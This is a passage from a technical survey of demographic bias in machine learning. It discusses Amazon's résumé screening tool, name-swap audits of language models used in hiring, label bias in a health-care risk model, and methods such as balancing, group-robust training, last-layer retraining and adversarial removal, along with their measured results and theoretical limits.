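### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case from industry is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 to give job applicants one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. By 2015, the company had realized that the tool did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool lowered the scores of résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

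Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found, but the programs might still have discriminated in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that the recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Dastin attributes the bias to training on ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. As in the Adult dataset, unequal numbers of men and women alone wouldn't create an association between sex and the label. The explanation works if women were hired at a lower rate, or if the models learned to favour résumés that resembled those of past applicants. Dastin doesn't say what label the models learned to predict, so we can't tell from the article which of these happened.

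The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon had built 500 models that recognized some 50,000 terms, and some of those terms probably got arbitrary weights. The penalties for women's colleges and clubs fit the shortcut explanation well, but the case doesn't prove the cause without the data or a measured gap, so it serves mainly as an illustration of Type II bias.

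### Language models that screen applicants

Employers can now ask a general language model to judge applicants. Auditors test such models by changing the name on a résumé, as economists have long done with real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the recent audits, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview, judging 24,024 pairs for 6,006 real job postings. Thirteen models judged 48,048 pairs each in the gender test.

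The table gives differences in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | White minus Black names | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large US companies. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of these results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

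Because only the names differed, the audit shows that they affected the decisions. The two profiles got different answers in 5.8% of pairs with GPT-3.5 Turbo and in about 15% with Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these differences cancelled out, so the average gap understates how often the names changed a decision. Testing pairs with two White names or two Black names would show how much of this was a response to race rather than arbitrary sensitivity to wording.

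Other audits also find that many models favour women, but not that all do so consistently. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes an earlier test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. The study suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and whether the job description uses gendered language. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements and found that it strongly affected gender and racial bias. Removing the explicit demographic label from the prompt provided evidence that the models were responding to the label itself.

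*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its results about as much as the demographic bias it is meant to measure. A gap of one or two points under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a company's screening system.

### Whether training data explain the audits

None of these hiring audits traces a gap to an association in the training data. Gao and colleagues suggest that older models reproduced patterns in the text they learned from and that later training to improve behaviour reversed them. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from one model.

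The theory of Type II bias also fits general language models less well than it fits classifiers. A classifier learns to predict a label from labeled examples, so researchers can count how often each label occurs with each attribute. A general language model first learns to predict text and is then trained on instructions and preferences. It may never have been trained on a dataset of applicants labeled with hiring decisions.

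Models with public training data allow a partial test. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B's training text with what the model wrote. Before any instruction training, the proportions of men and women that the model associated with different occupations correlated strongly with those in the training text. The model also mentioned women less often than the training text did.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through its later training. They asked four successive versions to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. Compared with the version before instruction training, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage and 3.1 times as high after the last.

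The data for the first stage don't explain this shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in about 2.1 million examples, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. If the model had simply copied the association between occupation and gender, it should have written about more men. The relative pattern across occupations persisted, however, with secretaries most likely to be women and carpenters least likely.

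Together, the two studies suggest that associations in text influence which occupations a model links with women, but that later training can change the overall balance for other reasons. Both measured associations in the models' writing, which may not predict how the same models would rate applicants.

### Biased labels and other explanations

In some systems, bias comes from the label the model is trained to predict. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a model that US health care providers used to select patients for extra care. The model predicted spending, which its developers treated as a measure of how much care people needed. It estimated spending well for all groups, but Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, because less access to care had kept Black patients' spending low relative to their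 needs.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,600 in the other, and patients qualify at $10,000 of predicted spending. People in the first group need five conditions to qualify, and people in the second need seven. Even a perfect prediction of spending would produce this disparity, so better training data on spending can't remove it. Giving the model more information about group membership could make it worse, since the model would predict the second group's lower spending more accurately.

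A second measure can reveal the problem, as the number of chronic conditions did here. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the second measure depends on true need in the same way in every group, and people with the same score differ on it by group, they must also differ in true need. Finding no difference on the second measure doesn't show that true need is equal without further assumptions, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference.

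*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias in toxicity models: who uses the website, how researchers select comments for labelling, and the biases of the people who label them. If these raters wrongly label harmless comments about some identities as toxic, a model can learn to associate those identities with toxicity.

Several explanations can therefore fit the same gap, but they predict different results in further tests:

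| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| A shortcut | Changing only the attribute changes predictions, and the association is weaker among the people the model is used on than in its training data |
| A real difference in base rates | Reliable outcomes for those people show the same difference between groups as the training data |
| Biased labels | People with the same score differ by group on a more reliable measure, or careful relabelling changes the gap |
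| Too few examples | More training examples from the small group, with its label proportions unchanged, reduce the gap |

Swapping names or pronouns can't by itself show whether a model learned to use an attribute because of a real difference, a biased label or an accident of data collection, because its predictions will change after the swap in each case. If the predictions don't change, the model may still be using substitutes for the attribute, as in the biographies without gender words.

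The toxicity experiment comes closest to isolating the association, because the researchers had the training data, could change them, and knew the correct labels of their test sentences. Outsiders who audit a hiring system can usually test only how it responds to different inputs. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Evidence about the cause of any discrimination would have to include what the software learned to predict and whose records it learned from.

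## What happens when the association or the attribute is removed

If an association in the training data makes a network use a protected attribute, breaking the association should make the network use the attribute less. The explanation also requires the attribute to lower the training loss, the network to encode it, and the last layer to give it weight. Methods for removing bias interrupt different steps in this process, so their results also test the explanation.

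| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Balancing | How often each label occurs with each attribute in training |
| Group-robust training | How much a shortcut helps the network meet its training goal |
| Separate classifiers per group | How differences in label frequency affect the final scores |
| Last-layer retraining | How much weight the prediction gives to features the network already has |
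| Adversarial removal | Whether the features contain the attribute |

### Balancing labels and attributes

A developer can balance a training set by discarding examples of the common combinations of label and attribute, or by showing the network the rare ones more often. Researchers can test the effect cleanly on Waterbirds because its images are composites, which lets them put any bird on any background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained the same kind of network on three versions of the dataset. Accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched 95% of the time, and 91.9% when it matched half the time. Balancing also helped with a protected attribute in Brown and colleagues' X-ray data, where it nearly eliminated unfairness by age.

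Collections of real faces are harder to balance without changing something else. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Tadesse (2025) combined existing collections into one with equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. Training a standard gender classifier on it cut the largest gap in true positive rate between racial groups by more than half. Equal shares remove both the shortage of some groups and any association between race and gender, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the gap.

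Showing rare examples more often adds no new information about them. When Wang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10S, the set of colour and grayscale photographs, accuracy rose only from 88.5% to 89.1%. Without random cropping and flipping, it fell to 79.2% because the network overfitted to the repeated images. On CelebA, which is larger and has weaker associations, the method worked best of those they compared. It raised average precision, weighted to count men and women equally, from 74.7% to 77.6% across 34 facial attributes.

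Balancing normally requires attribute labels, which many datasets lack. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) instead guessed which examples conflict with the association. Kumar trained a network until it fit the data, blurred every training image, and flagged those whose predicted class changed. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the conflicting images but only 3.5% to 7.3% of the aligned ones. Kumar then retrained the network, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling used the true group labels.

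Kumar argues that the network's predictions on the conflicting images were fragile because it had memorized those images one by one. This fits the theory of memorization in large models, but a simpler explanation is possible. Heavy blur hides a bird's details and leaves the colour of the background, so a network that then relies on the background will change its answer on exactly the conflicting images. Either way, the method's success suggests that the network relied on the background. Blurring might not find the conflicting examples for sex or race, because the signs of those attributes can be as fine as those of the label. The evidence also comes from only one dataset and one training run per method, and the baseline was weak compared with Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network, which reached 74.9% on the standard Waterbirds data.

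### Bias that survives balancing

Balancing can equalize only the attributes and labels that somebody has recorded. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the rest stay unbalanced, using two image collections, COCO for objects and imSitu for activities. They discarded images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and women. They then trained networks to recognize the objects or activities, and trained another network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from those networks' outputs.

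The attacker's accuracy is called leakage, and guessing at random gives 50%. Even correct labels leak some gender if the labels are associated with it. The team therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model, measured their leakage, and counted only the excess as bias amplification. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
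|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from the model | 70.5 | 63.2 | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | 60.5 | 52.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Amplification | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing the data by gender did not reduce amplification. The proposed reason is that unlabelled features still correlate with gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but the cooking images often include unlabelled children. A network can learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across all the images, the network will predict cooking more often for women, even if it doesn't use gender itself. Consistent with this, covering people completely in the COCO images reduced amplification on the original data to 5.3 points but did not eliminate it.

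The study is weaker evidence about the predictions themselves. The attacker received the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, and scores contain more information. A score that is slightly higher for women can reveal gender without changing any predictions. Part of the measured amplification may therefore reflect gender being encoded in the scores rather than used to make predictions. Balancing also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and made the network less accurate, but it did reduce total leakage in COCO by about seven points.

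Proxies also make corrections to tabular data less effective. Ceccon and colleagues note that a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, can reveal gender even when no single feature does. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) looked for decisions in the Adult dataset that would have been different without the explicit signs of a protected attribute, and reversed them. This raised the disparate impact ratio for sex, which divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's, from 0.078 to 0.449. US employment guidelines use 0.80 as a rule-of-thumb minimum. The paper attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and hours worked, which are correlated with sex. But women in Adult have the higher income only 36% as often as men, so a perfectly accurate model would have a ratio of 0.36. The corrected decisions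 were therefore closer to parity than the true labels, and the remaining disparity is not clear evidence of a shortcut.

### Changing what lowers the loss

Group-robust training changes the training objective but not the data. The best-known version, Group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever combination of label and attribute currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Under this objective, the shortcut no longer helps. The lender's most accurate rule overall is right for only 62.1% of the creditworthy applicants in group 0, while the rule based on x alone is right 84.1% of the time in all four combinations. A lender who cares about the worst combination will therefore choose the rule based on x alone.

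In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, worst-group accuracy for classifying blond hair in CelebA was 88.9% with Group DRO and 46.9% with ordinary training. The gain is smaller on medical data. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained networks on CheXpert for four diagnostic tasks and compared eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Group DRO reduced the average violation of equalized odds from 15.4 to 12.4 points, while AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.821. Resampling the training data reduced the violation only to 14.3 points. The unequal errors may also have had other causes, such as differences in how disease looks across groups, which changing the training objective would not remove.

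In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues used a more direct method, supplying the network with the attribute during training. They took features that already identified the attribute and added them to the network's own features just before the last layer. The last layer could read the attribute from the added features, so learning it in the rest of the network brought little benefit. Afterwards, they removed the added features and retrained the last layer.

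They tested this on photographs of faces in which gender, the label, matched race in 90% of the training images. Accuracy on images that didn't fit this pattern rose from 79.1% to 93.3%. This and the accuracy on balanced data imply that the gap between racial groups in predicted gender shrank from about 17 points to 2 points in the opposite direction. With age as the attribute, the gap shrank from about 52 points to 13. The training images and their associations were the same with and without the added features, so this is good evidence that networks learn a protected attribute because it lowers the loss.

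### A separate classifier for each group

Wang and colleagues' best method on CIFAR-10S used one network for all images, but with separate last layers for colour and grayscale images. The lending example shows why this can work. A classifier trained only on group 1 would learn the log-odds 2x + 1.39, and one trained only on group 0 would learn 2x − 1.39, where the constants reflect each group's repayment rate. The lender can score every applicant with both classifiers, without knowing their group, and add the results. The two constants cancel and leave 4x, so the decision depends on x alone.

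On CIFAR-10S, adding the two sets of scores raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. The split of each class's predictions between the two versions of the test set went from 57 to 43 to almost even. Using only the classifier for an image's own group gave 88.9%, hardly better than ordinary training, as the example would suggest, because the constant remains. On CelebA, the method raised weighted average precision from 74.7% to 76.3%. It helped with every facial attribute for which more than 80% of the positive examples came from one sex. For weaker associations, the loss from training each classifier on fewer examples was sometimes larger than the gain.

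### Networks that know more than they use

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks with poor accuracy on conflicting examples had often learned the core features anyway. They tested the Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. The network trained without any conflicting images, which had scored 38.4% in its worst group, scored 94% on this test, nearly as high as a network trained on plain backgrounds.

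This suggests a simple repair, which is to retrain only the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, does this on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, about as high as with Group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. For toxic comments in CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. The features did not change, including whatever they contained about sex or identity, so a network can keep encoding an attribute and still use it much less.

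Qiu and colleagues saw the same thing inside their small networks, where retraining the last layer sharply lowered the weights on the shortcut neurons relative to the weights on the core-feature neurons.

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that networks cluster the features of each class too tightly on the training data, and that fresh data correct this. Their experiments did not support this explanation. Retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the fresh data had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the balance was better. Methods that seemed to work without group labels had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving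 more weight to examples the network got wrong. By separating the effect of retraining from the effect of balance, these experiments support the view that the association is what matters.

#### When the features are not good enough

Retraining the last layer can't recover what a network has not learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also built images with a simple shortcut in the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder core feature in the bottom half. Networks trained only on images where the two matched misclassified every conflicting image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recognize the core feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck, which are much harder to tell apart than 0 and 1. When 1% or 5% of the training images conflicted, the core feature was recoverable in every case.

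*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that noise matters as well as difficulty. In theory, ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the shortcut. If they are noisier, training on the biased data can leave the network with worse features than it started with. This is a realistic risk in medicine, where signs of disease may be subtle while signs of sex or age are obvious. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

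#### Rescaling the features

Another repair counters the preference for simple features. If a shortcut varies five times as much as the core feature, a classifier needs only a fifth of the weight on it for the same effect. The max-margin classifier minimizes the sum of squared weights, and the shortcut adds only 1/25 as much to that sum. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage by whitening the features before fitting the last layer. Whitening transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, and it requires no group labels.

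Their artificial data had a shortcut of this size, 90% aligned examples, and many noise features. Without whitening, the classifier used the shortcut for the aligned examples and used the noise features to fit the conflicting ones, the memorization that Sagawa and colleagues described. With whitening, their formula for very large datasets gives the core feature a weight of 0.97 and the shortcut a weight of 0.02 after adjusting for its larger scale. They also report improvements on standard benchmarks. The method depends on the shortcut having more variance than the core feature. If the core feature has more, whitening removes an advantage that had been protecting the predictions from the shortcut.

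### Removing the attribute from the features

Adversarial removal tries to stop the network from encoding the attribute at all. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the attribute from the first network's features. The first network then learns to minimize

task loss − μ × critic's loss,

so it does well by predicting the label while making the critic fail. The number μ sets how much accuracy to give up for this.

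In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, adversarial removal cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Combining removal with balancing cut amplification further, to 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but reduced accuracy more. Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10S, where removal widened the split in predictions from 57–43 to about 60–40 and lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 84%. Removal did erase some information about colour from the features, as a classifier's accuracy at recognizing it fell from 99% to 78%.

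The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The COCO study measured how well one network could guess gender from another's outputs, which is close to what the method trains against. The CIFAR-10S study measured accuracy on balanced data, where a method that damages useful features does badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who works as a nurse. The job is correlated with gender but also matters for the loan, so removing everything correlated with gender would remove information the bank needs.

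Attempts to remove the attribute may also fail. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training left the violation of equalized odds at 15.7 points, and a classifier could still predict sex from the features 86.0% of the time, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training. Because so little information about sex was removed, this result is weak evidence about the effects of successful removal. Their own method, which separates disease features from demographic features, reduced the violation to 10.9 points with almost no loss of AUROC. A classifier could still predict sex 82.5% of the time, so the improvement did not require erasing that information.

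#### The critique of fair representation learning

Adversarial removal is one form of fair representation learning, a group of methods that strip protected attributes from features. Jones and colleagues argue that developers often use these methods to improve predictions on test data with the same distribution as the training data, but that removing an attribute ordinary training would have used can't improve those predictions.

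Researchers trained networks on eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, mostly comparing ordinary training with one adversarial method. When training and test data came from the same unaltered dataset, removing the attribute never clearly improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

They then planted a bias in one group's training data and tested on unaltered data, where removing the attribute might be expected to help. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when they had corrupted that group's images and the network could easily tell the groups apart. It gave little benefit when they had made disease rates differ between the groups or mislabelled some patients. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both, probably because the faint signs of the attribute were mixed up with signs of disease. Across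 all three kinds of bias, removal worked better the more easily a network could recognize the attribute (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.56 for the two groups).

Makar and D'Amour's theory predicts the failure with unequal disease rates. Making features independent of the attribute enforces demographic parity on the training data, which pushes predictions in the wrong direction when disease rates differ. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against this form of removal than against the idea that the association causes the bias. Yang and colleagues found that networks with less demographic encoding had smaller gaps at other hospitals, which is compatible with the critique because the data there differed from the training data.

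### A limit on removing the attribute

Li and colleagues proved in 2023 that removal has a cost that grows with the association. Let Z be the feature a network has learned, I(Z;Y) the information it carries about the label, and I(Z;A) the information it carries about the attribute. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The proof takes two lines:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z; Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A),

I(Z;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|Z,A) ≤ H(Y|A).

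The first line holds because a feature can't carry less information about the label and attribute together than about the label alone. The second holds because uncertainty about a label is never negative. Anything the feature reveals about the label therefore either comes with information about the attribute or concerns the part of the label that the attribute doesn't determine. If a method removes the attribute completely, I(Z;A) is zero and the feature can carry at most H(Y|A) of information about the label. If the attribute also determines the label, H(Y|A) is zero, so the feature carries no information about the label and the network can only guess.

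Suppose two labels and two groups are equally common and 95% of examples are aligned. H(Y|A) is then 0.20 nats out of a possible 0.69, which limits a classifier without the attribute to about 80% accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's result about demographic parity gives a much stricter limit of 55%, because the groups' label rates differ by 90 points and their error rates must add up to at least that much. The information bound is therefore correct but can greatly understate the loss of accuracy.

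#### Where the bound applies

Both limits apply to the data that define the association, usually the training data. They don't limit accuracy on data without the association. For example, suppose a network recognizes hair colour perfectly and ignores sex. If all the women and none of the men in the training data are blond, the network's features reveal everyone's sex, so I(Z;A) is as high as it can be. On balanced data, the same features still identify hair colour perfectly but reveal nothing about sex. The network was never biased, and a method that forced I(Z;A) to zero on the training data would have stripped its features of information about hair colour.

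In one BAdd experiment, each handwritten digit had its own background colour in 99.9% of the training images. H(Y|A) was about 0.01 nats, compared with 2.3 nats of total uncertainty for ten equally common digits, so a feature independent of colour in training could carry almost no information about the digit. On test images where every colour was equally common for every digit, ordinary training reached 11.8% accuracy and BAdd reached 91.7%. One training image in a thousand whose colour didn't match its digit was enough for BAdd to learn the digits, because it didn't require features to be independent of colour in the training data.

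#### Breaking points

Li and colleagues looked for the strength of association at which existing methods stop working. They used Colored MNIST, in which each digit has its own colour with some random variation. The smaller the variance, the better colour predicts the digit. The test images had random colours. A method's breaking point is the largest variance at which it was no longer significantly better than ordinary training over 15 runs:

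| Method | How it works | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | Minimizes estimated information shared by features for the label and features for the attribute | 0.002 |
| BackMI | Minimizes estimated information about the attribute in the features | 0.007 |
| LNL | Does the same with a different estimate | 0.009 |
| EnD | Pushes apart the features of examples with the same attribute | 0.012 |

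Earlier studies had tested only variances from 0.02 to 0.05, where all four methods work. The experiment is good evidence that a method that succeeds with a moderate association may still fail with a strong one. The bound only partly explains this result. It depends on the data and not on the method, so it can't explain why one method kept working until the variance was six times smaller than the level at which another failed. It also doesn't explain why ordinary training failed, since ordinary training doesn't have to remove the attribute.

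The team also tested six methods on the extreme CelebA set, in which sex always matched hair colour. The methods were 63% to 67% accurate on balanced images, compared with 66% for ordinary training. On conflicting images they were 29% to 34% accurate, no better than the 34% for ordinary training. These figures imply parity gaps of 64 to 70 points, so none of the methods noticeably reduced the bias. On the extreme version of Adult, all six scored between 50% and 51%, the same as ordinary training.

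Li and colleagues also report that the features kept almost all their information about sex, with I(Z;A) between 0.55 and 0.57 nats compared with 0.57 for ordinary training. But the hypothetical perfect network would also score 0.57 on this set, so I(Z;A) can't be used here to distinguish it from a biased one. The accuracy on conflicting images shows that the methods failed.

### When the data cannot identify the shortcut

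The failure on the extreme sets has a more basic cause than the bound, which is that the training data are the same whichever attribute is the target. Suppose one developer wants to recognize blond hair and another wants to recognize women, and both use the extreme CelebA set. Their photographs, target labels and protected-attribute labels are all identical, so any training method that uses only these data will give both developers the same network. For a photograph of a dark-haired woman or a blond man, the network's answer is right for one developer and wrong for the other. Its accuracies on such photographs must therefore add up to 100% across the two tasks, so it can't be better than chance at both.

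So a network that is right about hair in 34% of these photographs is right about sex in the other 66%. The data don't identify which feature is the shortcut, so a different method could reverse the figures only if it happened to rely on hair, and it would then work poorly for the second developer.

That information has to come from other data, either a small balanced set for retraining the last layer, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, or earlier training on other images. Their Waterbirds networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which may be partly why they recognized birds so well after seeing no conflicting examples. Jones and colleagues note that developers rarely have an unbiased dataset, and that a developer who had one could train on it directly. Last-layer retraining needs far fewer examples than training a whole network,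 but somebody must still find and label them.

*SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) addresses the need for outside information with a filter that removes the protected attribute from the input itself, for example by altering a photograph, while trying to preserve everything else. The filter does not use the target label, so it can learn from data collected for other purposes. With only the Colored MNIST training data, the method still had a breaking point, though at a stronger association than the other methods. It had no breaking point when it had access to a broader outside distribution.
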